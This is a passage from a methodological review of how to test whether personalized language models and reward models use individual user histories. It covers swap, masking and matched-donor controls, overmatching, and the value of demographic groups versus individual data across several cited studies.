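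Similarity also mattered among the random donors. For every 0.01 increase in cosine similarity, the swap lowered accuracy by about 1.2 points less. It made little difference whether the articles came from one person. When Romanova and colleagues built composites with a similarity of only 0.90, accuracy was 75.8%, the same as with a similar user's history.

The remaining 0.9 points are uncertain. Resampling both training runs and users gives a 95% interval from 0.1 to 1.8 points, but an interval based only on differences between the three training runs is wider, from −0.3 to 2.1. The lead also depends on how the composites were built. Without category matching, the right history led by 1.2 points in the main version, by an average of 1.4 over several rebuilt versions, and by 1.7 when similarity was measured with a different embedding model.

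The composites did better than the model trained without histories. The composite matched on categories beat that model by about 1.3 points, more than half of the 2.3-point utility gap, although it contained nothing the user had written. Most of the benefit of a history in this task may come from its mix of subjects. But this comparison is between separately trained models, and training noise alone can make their scores differ by a point.

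The pattern was similar when Romanova and colleagues put the histories into the prompt as ordinary text, without training the language model on the task. This is closer to how a language model judge uses past comparisons. Accuracy was 66.2% with the user's own history, 63.9% with a similar user's, 60.7% with none and 58.3% with a random user's. A similar user's history gave 58% of the improvement over no history that the user's own gave.

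### Why masking at test time overstates the gain

In the table, the trained no-user baseline is 2.6 points more accurate than the masked model, although neither sees the user's history. Unlike the masked model, the baseline learned to get as much as possible from the article alone. More than half of the 4.8-point loss from masking therefore comes from removing an input the model had learned to depend on.

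A simple model shows why this happens. Suppose the outcome to predict is

y = x + h + noise

where x is the evidence in the article and h is the evidence in the history. Both have a mean of zero and a variance of one. They have a correlation of ρ, because people tend to write about the same subjects repeatedly. A model with the right history predicts x + h. If a mask sets h to its average of zero, the model predicts x and its squared error rises by 1. A model trained without histories predicts (1 + ρ)x, because x also contains some information about h. Its squared error is only 1 − ρ² higher than with the right history.

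In the same model, swapping in a donor whose evidence has a correlation of c with the user's adds 2(1 − c) to the squared error. The next table gives the added error for ρ = 0.5 and illustrative values of c.

| Condition | Added squared error | Value when ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Very close donor, c = 0.9 | 2(1 − c) | 0.20 |
| Trained without histories | 1 − ρ² | 0.75 |
| Similar donor, c = 0.6 | 2(1 − c) | 0.80 |
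| Masked | 1 | 1.00 |
| Random donor, c = 0 | 2 | 2.00 |

The conditions rank in the same order as in the news study. Masking with the average history overstates the benefit here even though that history is a normal input, so the problem isn't only that a mask can be an unusual input for a neural network.

*Do Search-Augmented Recommenders Use the Latest Search Episode?* (Ding, 2026) found a similar difference between masking and matched replacement in a recommender system. The system, UniSAR, ranks items using a person's past searches as well as the items they chose. Its score is the reciprocal rank of the right item (1 if it comes first, 1/2 if second, and so on). In 66,139 test cases, masking all the past searches lowered the average score by 0.002 to 0.005 in each of three trained models, so the searches seemed to help. Ding then replaced them with other real searches of similar category,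 length and frequency. The right item changed position in about 44% of cases, but on average the original searches were no better than the replacements.

Ding gives two possible reasons. The replacements may have kept the category information that UniSAR uses, or the mask may have disrupted a model that rarely receives one. A test on artificial data supports the second possibility. Even when the latest search had no influence on the right answer, masking it changed the score, this time raising it by 0.004 to 0.007. Masking can therefore raise or lower the score by itself. The test could also detect real dependence on a search, since masking lowered the score by about 0.05 when Ding made the search strongly relevant.

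A small movie-tagging experiment by Romanova and colleagues shows that masking a user's history can be a misleading baseline. For users the model had not trained on, accuracy was 50.0% with the right history and 45.1% with the history masked, an apparent gain of 4.9 points. But accuracy was 49.6% with a random user's history and 50.1% with a similar user's, so the gain did not depend on having the right user's history. The experiment used one training run and had no model trained without histories, so it can't show whether histories help at all in this task.

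### What the news model used

To see how much of the random swap gap came from subject matter, Romanova and colleagues gave the model only the six category labels from a history, without any article text. Accuracy was 76.7% with the user's own labels and 68.0% with a random user's. This 8.7-point difference is 86% of the gap with full histories, although the model had never trained on bare labels.

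The labels reproduce the harm done by a wrong history better than the benefit of the right one. Even with the user's own labels, the model was 0.4 points less accurate than the model trained without histories. The model with labels also wasn't just choosing the most common category in the history, because that rule would have been right only 43.6% of the time, compared with 47.6% for always choosing the most common category overall.

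The right history helped mainly when it contained an article in the correct category. That was true for 850 of the 1,605 test articles, and on those it raised accuracy by 9.7 points over masking. On the other 755 it made accuracy 0.7 points lower. Swaps with a similar user gave a more complicated result:

| Where the correct category appeared | Test articles | Lead of the right history over a similar user's |
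|---|---|---|
| Only in the user's history | 236 | 9.6 |
| In both histories | 614 | 3.0 |
| Only in the donor's history | 183 | −4.6 |
| In neither history | 572 | about 4.4 |

The last row follows from the others and the overall average. When only the donor had written about the subject, the donor's history worked better than the user's own, as expected if the model mostly relies on related articles. But category matches can't explain the 4.4-point lead of the user's own history when neither history contained the right category. The model may have used finer similarities in subject or style, or it may have recognized users from its training data.

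Romanova and colleagues used the output check described earlier to rule out unusable answers as the cause of the differences in accuracy. In every condition with a history or a mask, between 99.6% and 99.9% of answers were valid category names.

The check matters more for models that haven't trained on the task. In another experiment, a language model read users' histories as text and predicted product ratings from 1 to 5. Its average error was 0.75 with no history, 1.03 with the right user's history and 1.57 with a random user's. The large apparent swap gap seems to come mostly from an increase in invalid answers. When Romanova and colleagues counted only valid ratings, the error stayed between 0.67 and 0.72 in every condition.

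### Users the model has not seen before

All 323 users in the main experiment also appear in the full training data, with different articles. The model could therefore memorize which categories go with a particular user's history. This would help, because always predicting each user's most common category in the training data is right 67.5% of the time. It would also explain part of the advantage of a user's own history over a similar user's, since the donor's history would lead the model to predict the wrong user's categories.

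To test this, Romanova and colleagues split the users in half, trained on one half and tested on both. The table shows how many points the right history leads by, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Compared with | Users seen in training | New users |
|---|---|---|
| A random user's history | 11.0 (8.0 to 14.1) | 7.9 (5.4 to 10.4) |
| Masking | 3.7 (1.7 to 5.6) | 0.8 (−0.7 to 2.3) |
| A similar user's history | 3.2 (0.9 to 5.7) | 0.65 (−1.1 to 2.2) |
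| Composite | 0.6 (−0.6 to 2.0) | 0.4 (−0.6 to 1.5) |
| Composite matched on categories | −0.1 (−1.2 to 1.0) | −0.4 (−1.5 to 0.5) |

For new users, swapping in a random user's history still lowered performance by 7.9 points, but their own history had no clear advantage over a similar user's, or even over masking, which tends to exaggerate the benefit. Reporting only the random swap would have suggested that the model personalizes well for people it has never seen.

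The intervals include a benefit of up to about 2 points over a similar user, so new users may still gain something. Each model also trained on only half of the users, which may have made it worse at using any history. The advantage for familiar users can be useful in practice, since a service with returning users can benefit from remembering what each of them usually writes about, though it could store that information more simply.

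### Replacing one record at a time

ENOUGH, the system that Liu and colleagues built to select records from a user's history, applies matched replacement to single records. It measures how likely a language model considers the user's real output y, given a set of records S in the prompt:

ℓ(S) = average log-probability per token of y, given S

For each record r in S, the system compares the value of the user's own record with the value of similar records from other people:

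own gain = ℓ(S) − ℓ(S without r)

replacement gain k = ℓ(S with r replaced by record k) − ℓ(S without r)

specificity of r = max(own gain, 0) − average over k of max(replacement gain k, 0)

It uses three replacements per record and counts negative gains as zero, so that a harmful replacement doesn't make the user's own record look more personal. Suppose the user's record adds 0.03 and the replacements add 0.02, 0.01 and −0.03. The specificity is 0.03 − (0.02 + 0.01 + 0) / 3 = 0.02. If the negative gain were kept, the replacements' average would be zero and the specificity would rise to 0.03.

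Liu and colleagues match records on context, relevance to the current task, length and date, but not on what the user did. For instance, to replace a journalist's record, the system looks for a similar article and ignores its headline. Matching the headlines too would remove the differences between people that the system is supposed to detect.

They tested the finished system on six LaMP tasks by changing the records in its prompts. They measured the gain as the increase in log-probability per token over a prompt with no records.

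| Records in the prompt | Gain | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 0.041 | 100% |
| Matched records from other users | 0.024 | 59% |
| Records with contexts and actions paired wrongly | 0.018 | 44% |
| Random records from other users | 0.012 | 29% |
| Another user's whole profile | 0.005 | 12% |

Swapping whole profiles would suggest that 88% of the gain depends on having the right user. With matched records, the share falls to 41%, because other people's records on similar subjects also help the language model do the task. A model trained on these tasks would probably have learned much of what the matched records provide, so the share of the gain that remains over a fair baseline could be even smaller.

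The system found three acceptable replacements for 87.5% of the selected records, and the comparison leaves out the rest. The unmatched records may include the most distinctive ones, in which case the test understates how much users differ. The replacements' averages on the matching variables differed from the originals' by about 0.04 standard deviations, compared with 0.18 for random records. Liu and colleagues describe the result as the effect of replacing records for one particular language model, not as a causal effect of user preferences.

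### Two earlier experiments with different results

Wu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Role of User Profile in the Personalization of Large Language Models*, had already separated the effect of a record's relevance from the effect of its belonging to the user, on the same six tasks. They added one record to each prompt, either random or relevant, and drew it either from anyone's records or from the user's own. They fine-tuned a separate small language model for each of the four combinations, so that no model was tested on a kind of history it hadn't seen in training.

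Compared with using no records, relevant records from other people improved movie tagging and paper title writing but made the other four tasks worse. Random records from the user did better on most tasks, and relevant records from the user did best on almost every task. Wu and colleagues conclude that information about the user matters more than similar content.

This result seems to contradict the news study, possibly because the tasks differ. Headlines, paper titles and tweets can reflect how a person writes, while a news article's category depends mostly on its subject. The matching was also looser. For other people's records, Wu and colleagues searched a random sample of everyone's records, about the size of one user's history. Someone who writes about the same few subjects will often have a closer match in their own history than in such a sample, so the user's own relevant records may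 also have been closer in content.

Wu and colleagues then combined the inputs of some records with the outputs of others. The user's own outputs, such as headlines or tags, accounted for most of the benefit, and in most tasks pairing each output with the right input hardly mattered. Predicting product ratings was an exception, since a number from 1 to 5 means little without the review it belongs to. Like a rating, a past choice between two responses contains almost no information unless the model is also given the responses.

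*PRIME* reports the opposite of the news study's result, with similar donors doing more damage than dissimilar ones. Its data come from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that changed their mind. The model has to pick out such a reply from others. Zhang, Beauchamp and Wang replaced each author's written profile and trained weights with those of the most similar author, fairly similar authors, authors in the middle of the range, or very different authors. Performance was best with the author's own profile and weights and worst with the most similar author's, and it partly recovered as the donors became less similar.

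They suggest that two people can post about the same subjects but find different replies convincing. A similar author's weights would then apply strongly to the post and push the model in the wrong direction, while a very different author's weights would have little effect and leave the model to rely on general knowledge. If so, matching on content can either increase or reduce a swap gap, depending on whether people interested in the same subjects also share preferences.

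The evidence for this explanation is limited. The test has 133 posts by 41 authors, and with a success rate near 45%, the standard error of one condition is about 4 points. Similarity was based on the authors' posts, and the most similar of 41 people may not be very similar. The swap also replaced trained weights, so it changed the model as well as its input. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that similar donors always give a smaller gap.

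### When close matching removes real personalization

A user's interests are part of what distinguishes them from other users. If the donors share those interests, the model's measured gain excludes any improvement that came from learning them. Epidemiologists call a similar mistake overmatching, which means choosing controls so similar to the patients that the comparison hides a real cause of the disease.

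Romanova and colleagues needed each user's real history to build the composites in the news study, so a composite contains information about the user even though other people wrote all of its articles. A perfect match would be identical to the user's own history, and the gap would be zero however much the model had learned about the user. The 0.9-point gap therefore measures what the user's own articles add to a close imitation of their subjects and categories, not the total value of knowing the user.

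Whether matching removes too much depends on what the model could have learned without user information. In the earlier example, half of all users want a chatbot to take sides on political questions and half want it to stay neutral. Suppose they form two equal groups by the subjects they usually discuss, and 80% of one group want neutrality while 80% of the other want the chatbot to take sides. A perfect personalized model is right 100% of the time with the user's own information, 68% with a donor from the user's group, and 50% with a random donor, so the matched swap gap is 32 points.

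As before, the utility gap is 20 points if the prompt shows which group the user belongs to and 50 points if it gives no hint. In the first case, matching has removed only information that a population model could already provide, and the swap gap is still larger than the utility gap. In the second, the user's interests are useful information that only the history provides, so the matched swap understates the benefit by 18 points.

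The utility gap reflects any useful information about the user, including their interests, so a matched swap cannot replace it. A matched swap is needed for a narrower claim, such as that a model has learned which answers someone prefers and not just which subjects they ask about.

### Matching histories of preference comparisons

To apply the rule in ENOUGH to past comparisons, a researcher would match the prompt and the responses but not which response was chosen. If a user compared a blunt and a tactful answer about a family argument, the researcher might substitute another person's comparison of a blunt and a tactful answer about a similar argument. If only the prompts were similar, the replacement might compare a long answer with a short one, and the model would lose its evidence about tact regardless of the other person's taste.

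PRISM needs this kind of matching because its participants wrote their own prompts. Suitable donors should exist for common subjects, since most clusters of similar prompts came from a broad mix of people. Unusual prompts will be harder to match, so researchers should report how many comparisons they left out.

Conversations in PRISM average 3.4 turns, according to *PRISM-X*. If a user's history includes other turns from the conversation under test, it will fit the test question better than any donor's history could. Researchers should remove those turns before comparing histories. They should also look for near-duplicates elsewhere in the history, as Romanova and colleagues did. When they removed the 9.7% of test articles closest to their user's history, the lead of the user's own history over a similar user's barely changed, from 3.6 to 3.7 points.

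Matched donors are worth building only if a random swap has an effect. Romanova and colleagues didn't build any for the four other LaMP tasks they tested, because random donors made almost no difference there. Matched donors aren't worth building for the reward models of Eldagla and colleagues on PRISM and Community Alignment either, because a random other user's direction predicted choices about as well as the user's own. Judges that read past comparisons in their prompt are better candidates for matched donors. P-GenRM lost about 8 points on PRISM with histories from similar users, but there was no random donor for comparison, so it is unclear how much the similarity mattered.

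Community Alignment offers the closest match because many people judged some of its prompts. Where two annotators saw the same responses, researchers can keep the prompt and responses and replace only one annotator's choice with the other's. This holds the subject, language and style of the history constant. It is also more realistic than reversing a user's choices, because the new choices come from a real person.

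The drawback is that people often agree. If two annotators make the same choice 70% of the time, replacing ten choices changes only three of them on average, and the model's output may barely change. In the news study, replacing two of a user's six articles with a random user's lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, while replacing four lowered it by 4.5 and replacing all six by 10.1. A small loss after an exact swap could mean either that the model doesn't use the user's choices or that too few of them changed. Researchers can distinguish these cases by reporting the loss separately for histories in which few and many choices changed.

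## Demographic groups as a step between the population and the individual

Donors with similar content control for what a user writes about, but a history can also show what kind of person wrote it. A reward model might infer from past choices that a user is older and conservative, and then predict what older conservatives usually prefer. This would improve on the population model, but a developer could get the same improvement from a short survey, without storing anyone's past choices. To measure how much of a gain comes from demographics, researchers train a model whose only information about the user is their demographic group.

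The per-user term then divides into two parts:

r_u(x, y) = r(x, y) + g_k(x, y) + d_u(x, y)

Here k is the user's group, g_k is the difference between the group's average score and the population's, and d_u is now only the part specific to the individual. The group-conditioned model, G in the earlier table of five models, learns r and g_k. Comparing its accuracy with that of the population model P and the personalized model A suggests what A is likely to have learned.

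If G does as well as A and both beat P, the personalized model has probably learned about groups, and the user's own comparisons add nothing to what can be predicted from age, country or politics. Members of a group may still disagree with one another, and A may have had too few comparisons per person to learn how they differ.

If A is more accurate than P but G is not, the gain comes from differences between individuals, or between groups that the chosen attributes don't capture. If all three are equally accurate, neither kind of conditioning has helped.

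When G falls between the two, both kinds of information contribute. In the invented example, the group accounted for a third of the utility gap.

G can even outperform A when users have made few comparisons, because the estimate of g_k uses data from everyone in the group, while the estimate of d_u depends on perhaps a dozen noisy choices. With so few comparisons, a personalized model should start from the average of the user's group instead of the population average.

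### How to condition on a group

The simplest method is to write the attributes into the prompt, for example "a woman, 40 to 44 years old, a college degree". Another is to give each group its own layer in the network. A third is to encode the attributes as a list of zeros and ones, which a small network turns into a vector.

Whichever method researchers use, the attributes have to interact with the content of the response, because adding the same constant to all of a group's scores doesn't change pairwise accuracy. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) describes a linear classifier of comments that makes this interaction explicit. It multiplies each word's value by an indicator for each attribute, such as "female" or "aged 18 to 24", so the same word can count for more in one group than in another.

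A group-conditioned model needs three controls of its own:

- **Shuffled attributes.** Before training, each person receives another person's complete profile. Unlike exchanging user identifiers one for one, this breaks up the real groups, because several people share a label.
- **Random groups of equal size.** These give the model the same number of extra parameters and the same amount of data per group. Shuffling a single attribute produces them automatically, but for groups found by an algorithm, researchers have to draw them separately.
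- People absent from training. If a model has learned what a group prefers, its predictions should also improve for members it has never seen.

Shuffling whole profiles also controls for the model's ability to recognize individuals. A person whose combination of attributes is unique still has a unique combination after the shuffle, so the model can still use it to recognize that person. Any improvement that remains after the shuffle comes from recognition or from extra parameters, so only the difference between real and shuffled profiles measures what the model has learned about groups.

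### The ecological fallacy

Orlikowski and colleagues (2023) found no significant benefit from group layers in their study of toxic comments, described earlier for its random groups. They tested gender, age, education and sexual orientation separately. The data contain 111,780 judgements of 22,360 comments, with about 22 judgements per annotator. The study covers text classification, so it applies to reward models by analogy.

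For women, the average F1 score was 62.2 without group layers, 62.3 with them and 62.4 with random groups. For men, the scores were 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6. The largest apparent gains were in small groups, where the scores also varied most.

Orlikowski and colleagues relate this to the ecological fallacy, the mistake of inferring an individual's behavior from their group's average. Suppose that 80% of people over 50 and 60% of younger people prefer response a, and that the two groups are the same size. A survey would easily detect this difference. But a population model and a model given each person's age would both predict a for everyone, and both would be right 70% of the time. Group membership changes a prediction only if the group's majority preference differs from the population's.

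The baseline already had a separate output layer for each annotator, so the experiment tested what groups add to individual data. This is a harder test than whether groups improve on a population model. Groups could still be useful when a system knows nothing else about a person.

### Attributes compared with identifiers

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) later ran both tests in *Beyond Demographics*. They combined five datasets in which people rated the intimacy of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of emails, the safety of chatbot conversations and the sentiment of tweets. The combined data has 147,297 ratings by 2,614 annotators, all in the United States, and includes each annotator's age, gender, race and education.

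The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B with the kind of output layer that reward models use, but trained it to predict rating categories instead of preferences. The model received the text alone or with the annotator's attributes, an arbitrary identifying number, or both. They chose the learning rate separately for each kind of input and trained every version with 30 random seeds. The text-only version learned from the same individual ratings as the others, so it is a data-matched population model.

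One split of the data tested the models on new texts rated by annotators who appeared in training, and the other tested them on annotators who did not.

| Input | New texts, familiar annotators | New annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Text and attributes | Small, consistent gain over text alone | Negligible gain |
| Text and identifier | Much larger gain | Negligible gain, as expected |
| Text, attributes and identifier | About the same as with the identifier alone | Negligible gain |

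If a model has learned how age or education relates to people's ratings, those attributes should help it predict ratings from someone it has never seen, which an identifier can't do. The attributes didn't help with new annotators, which suggests that the gain on familiar annotators came from something other than that relationship.

Orlikowski and colleagues suspected that the model was using combinations of attributes to recognize individuals. They compared annotators whose combination was unique in the test set with annotators who had the most common combinations. Adding attributes helped most for the unique profiles and did not consistently help for the common ones. In the intimacy data, 16 people were white women aged 18 to 24 with a college degree, while only one was a Pacific Islander man aged 45 to 49 who had not gone beyond high school. The model can learn that man's annotation habits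 from his profile as easily as from an ID number.

The study mentions another possibility, that people with rare profiles have had more distinctive experiences that influence their ratings. Shuffled profiles could separate the two explanations, because a stranger's unique profile should work just as well if the model only needs a unique label. The study left out politics, which is one of the most informative attributes in other data.

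### How quickly attributes identify people

Few attributes are needed before most people in a dataset the size of PRISM have a unique profile. If n people fall at random into C equally likely combinations, the share of people who are alone in theirs is approximately:

share alone ≈ e^(−n/C)

The table applies this to 1,500 people, with invented numbers of categories.

| Attributes | Combinations | People per combination | Share alone |
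|---|---|---|---|
| Age (6 bands) and gender (3) | 18 | 83 | 0% |
| Adding education (5) | 90 | 17 | 0% |
| Adding region (8) | 720 | 2.1 | 12% |
| Adding religion (5) | 3,600 | 0.42 | 66% |
| Adding politics (5) | 18,000 | 0.08 | 92% |

With finer categories, fewer attributes are needed to single people out. PRISM's participants come from 75 countries of birth, so age, gender and country alone would give 1,350 combinations. If participants were equally likely to fall into each one, about a third would have a unique profile. In real populations, some combinations are crowded and others nearly empty, so a few people are unique on only two attributes while others still belong to large groups after six.

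A model trained with all six attributes and tested on other conversations by the same people could therefore learn most of those people individually. Its lead over the population model would look like a group effect, although much of it would come from the individual step from G to A. Testing on new people or comparing only people with common profiles avoids this problem.

### Studies in which attributes helped

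In *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) reached the opposite conclusion from Orlikowski and colleagues, partly with the same toxicity data. They argue that single attributes are too coarse and that about 20 labels per person are too few to train a separate output layer for each annotator. Their model combines each annotator's eight attributes into one vector. Training pulls two annotators' vectors together when they give a text the same label and pushes them apart when they disagree.

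The table gives F1 scores for predicting individual labels with three different text encoders, the pretrained models that turn each comment into numbers.

| Encoder | Hate speech, text only | Hate speech, with attributes | Toxicity, text only | Toxicity, with attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | 0.415 | 0.725 | 0.486 | 0.645 |
| BERT | 0.698 | 0.708 | 0.593 | 0.629 |
| RoBERTa | 0.702 | 0.710 | 0.613 | 0.645 |

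Adding attributes improves on the best text-only model by 2.3 points on hate speech and 3.2 on toxicity. The gains in the main results are much larger, at 31 and 16 points, but those results use Sentence-BERT, and the text-only model is unusually weak with that encoder.

Even these gains may be overestimates. The text-only model was trained on the majority label for each comment, while the models with attributes were trained on individual labels. Zhang and Çöltekin also split the data by text, so most annotators in the test set appeared in the training set, and eight attributes are enough to identify many of them. A comparison with shuffled profiles would show how much of the gain depends on the attributes' meaning.

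They also found that annotators with the same level of education were near each other in the learned space 2.6 to 2.9 times as often as chance would predict. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model computes the vectors from the attributes. People with the same education would tend to be close together even if education had no effect on their labels.

### How much of the disagreement groups can explain

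*Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) estimates the most that demographic and other personal variables could contribute. It fits a regression to ten datasets of subjective judgements, with a separate baseline for each text. The personal variables explained at most 10.6% of the variance, and less than 5% in seven of the datasets. The dataset with the highest figure also recorded annotators' attitudes and behavior, such as media use. For comparison, similar variables explained 72% of the variance in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election.

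The regression is linear and ignores combinations of attributes, so a better model might explain more. An attribute that explains a small share of the variance can improve accuracy a great deal or not at all, and groups are most useful where the population is evenly divided. In the earlier example, where 80% of older and 60% of younger people prefer response a, age explains about 5% of the variance and adds nothing to accuracy. If the shares were 60% and 40%, age would explain 4% of the variance, but knowing it would raise accuracy from 50% to 60%.

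Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, compared demographics with information about the individual. They had a language model read some of a person's ratings and write a value profile, a short description of the values that might explain them. A second model then learned to predict the person's other ratings from the demographics, the value profile or the original ratings. They measured the information in each as:

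information = average loss without it − average loss with it

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual answer. Raising that probability from 50% to 60% lowers the loss by 0.18. Sorensen and colleagues trained a separate model for each condition, including one with no information about the rater. They tested all the models on people absent from training, so a model couldn't use a rare profile to identify someone whose answers were in the training data.

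Past ratings contained the most information, and value profiles preserved over 70% of it in the four large datasets. Demographics usually added little. The exception was OpinionQA, a set of US survey questions, where political affiliation was highly predictive and demographics contained more information than value profiles. Combining demographics with value profiles generally worked best, so the two partly complement each other. PRISM, one of the two smaller datasets, had about 8,000 comparisons, and its results were too noisy for firm conclusions.

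Demographic groups may be more useful when the goal is to predict what many people think. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, tested language models on three datasets of offensive text. When predicting individual annotators' judgments, prompted models had a balanced accuracy of 58.7% without demographics and at most 58.9% with them. But when the researchers averaged the predictions for each text and compared the average with the share of annotators who found the text offensive, including demographics lowered the squared error from 0.191 to as little as 0.128.

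Wang and colleagues explain this with a simple formula. If σ² is the variance of the purely individual part of people's judgements, the expected squared error for an average of n people is:

error = (model's error in predicting the average) + σ²/n

The individual part can hide a small improvement in the first term for one person, but it almost disappears across 80 people. In the data, no single attribute explained more than 6.2% of the disagreement about a text, and two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups.

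Part of the improvement in averages could come from varying the answers between annotators, even without any knowledge of their groups. A model that sees only the text has no basis for varying its yes-or-no answer in this way. If 40% of annotators find a comment offensive and the model always answers no, the squared error of its predicted average is 0.16. A model that answers yes for any 40% of them, even the wrong ones, predicts the average exactly. Better evidence of group knowledge comes from a test in which the models also predicted whether an annotator would differ from the general view. These predictions were informative mainly when a model first reasoned about how the text related to the annotator's background.

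An average can also hide losses for some groups. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) reports that demographic prompts helped the groups that model judges already favored and harmed the rest. The study used three tasks from *Beyond Demographics* and at most two attributes at a time.

### Demographics in reward models

The most direct comparison for preference judgements is in the benchmark Ryan and colleagues built from PRISM. They gave Llama models of three sizes different information about each participant and had the models pick the preferred response, without further training.

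| Information about the user | 3B | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.7% | 52.8% | 54.4% |
| Demographics | 55.0% | 54.1% | 53.9% |
| Examples of the user's past choices | 51.7% | 54.9% | 57.8% |
| Persona written from past choices | 51.1% | 53.7% | 53.8% |

Each figure has a margin of about 1.2 points. Demographics worked better than past choices for the smallest model, about equally well for the middle one, and worse for the largest. The same participants can therefore appear to differ mainly by group or mainly as individuals, depending on which model is used.

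These models had not trained on the participants' choices, so they couldn't use a rare profile to identify a participant. But the demographic condition used a prompt from another paper, and the smallest model may have benefited from its wording. Swapping demographics between participants while keeping the same prompt would test this. All the figures are well below the 63.5% that the largest model reached after training on pooled comparisons, so they don't show what demographics would add to a strong population model.

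The other evidence from PRISM is mostly negative. In *PRISM-X*, prompts listing age, gender and employment performed worse than the fine-tuned personalized model. Raj tested whether age, gender, region, education, political orientation or English fluency could explain how participants used the rating scale. Only gender had a significant effect after correcting for multiple tests, and it explained 1.8% of the variation in how generous their ratings were. Where Eldagla and colleagues found no benefit from per-user terms, there was no measured individual gain for groups to explain.

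In Community Alignment, a comparison in Italian very probably comes from an annotator in Italy. Adding the country to a population model that reads the prompt might therefore change little, even if preferences differ greatly between countries, because the prompt's language already indicates the likely country.

### Groups learned from people's choices

Instead of using demographics, an algorithm can group people who make similar choices. One method trains K reward models and assigns each user to the one that best predicts that user's training comparisons:

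cluster of u = the k that maximizes Σ log P_k(user u's choices)

It then retrains each model on its members' comparisons and repeats both steps. Cluster models need less data per person than individual models, and they can capture differences that no survey question covers.

Sorensen and colleagues similarly clustered people using value profiles. They picked a few profiles to represent everyone and assigned each person to the one that best predicted some of that person's ratings. Two clusters preserved 51% of the information in people's past ratings on OpinionQA and 60% on DICES, a dataset of chatbot safety ratings. On both datasets, eight clusters did about as well as a separate profile for each person. Learned clusters also predicted ratings better than the best single demographic attribute with at least as many groups.

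On OpinionQA, the clusters largely separated liberals from conservatives, although the algorithm had no demographic data. On DICES, they cut across every demographic group, and the two-cluster version mostly separated people sensitive to toxic language from people who tolerated it. This difference in sensitivity may be less useful to a reward model, just as knowing how PRISM participants use the rating scale didn't improve pairwise accuracy.

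Learned clusters also differ from demographic groups as an intermediate step, because assigning a new user to a cluster requires some of that user's own choices. A gain from clusters is therefore already a gain from individual data, in a simplified form. It shows that a few types of people may be enough, but it doesn't show that a survey could replace a user's past choices.

A small study of reward models illustrates the controls needed when annotators are clustered. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) used the choices of 21 TL;DR annotators. They learned a vector for each annotator, divided the annotators into two groups by vector and trained a reward model for each group. The two models picked the preferred summary 53.2% and 52.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for one model trained on everyone.

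Shashidhar and colleagues conclude that the group models fit their members better. But the 52.1% covers all 21 annotators, and the pooled model might have scored 53% on the first group alone if its members were more consistent or closer to the majority. The group model and the pooled model need to be compared on the same people's held-out choices. All three scores are also close to chance, while Dong and colleagues' population model reached 64% on choices by five annotators from the same dataset, so a stronger pooled model could remove the whole gain.

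The study had no random groups for comparison either. Using two models instead of one doubles the number of parameters but gives each model only part of the data, so splitting the annotators could itself raise or lower performance. Repeatedly dividing the 21 annotators at random into groups of the same sizes would show how often a gain of about one point appears by chance.
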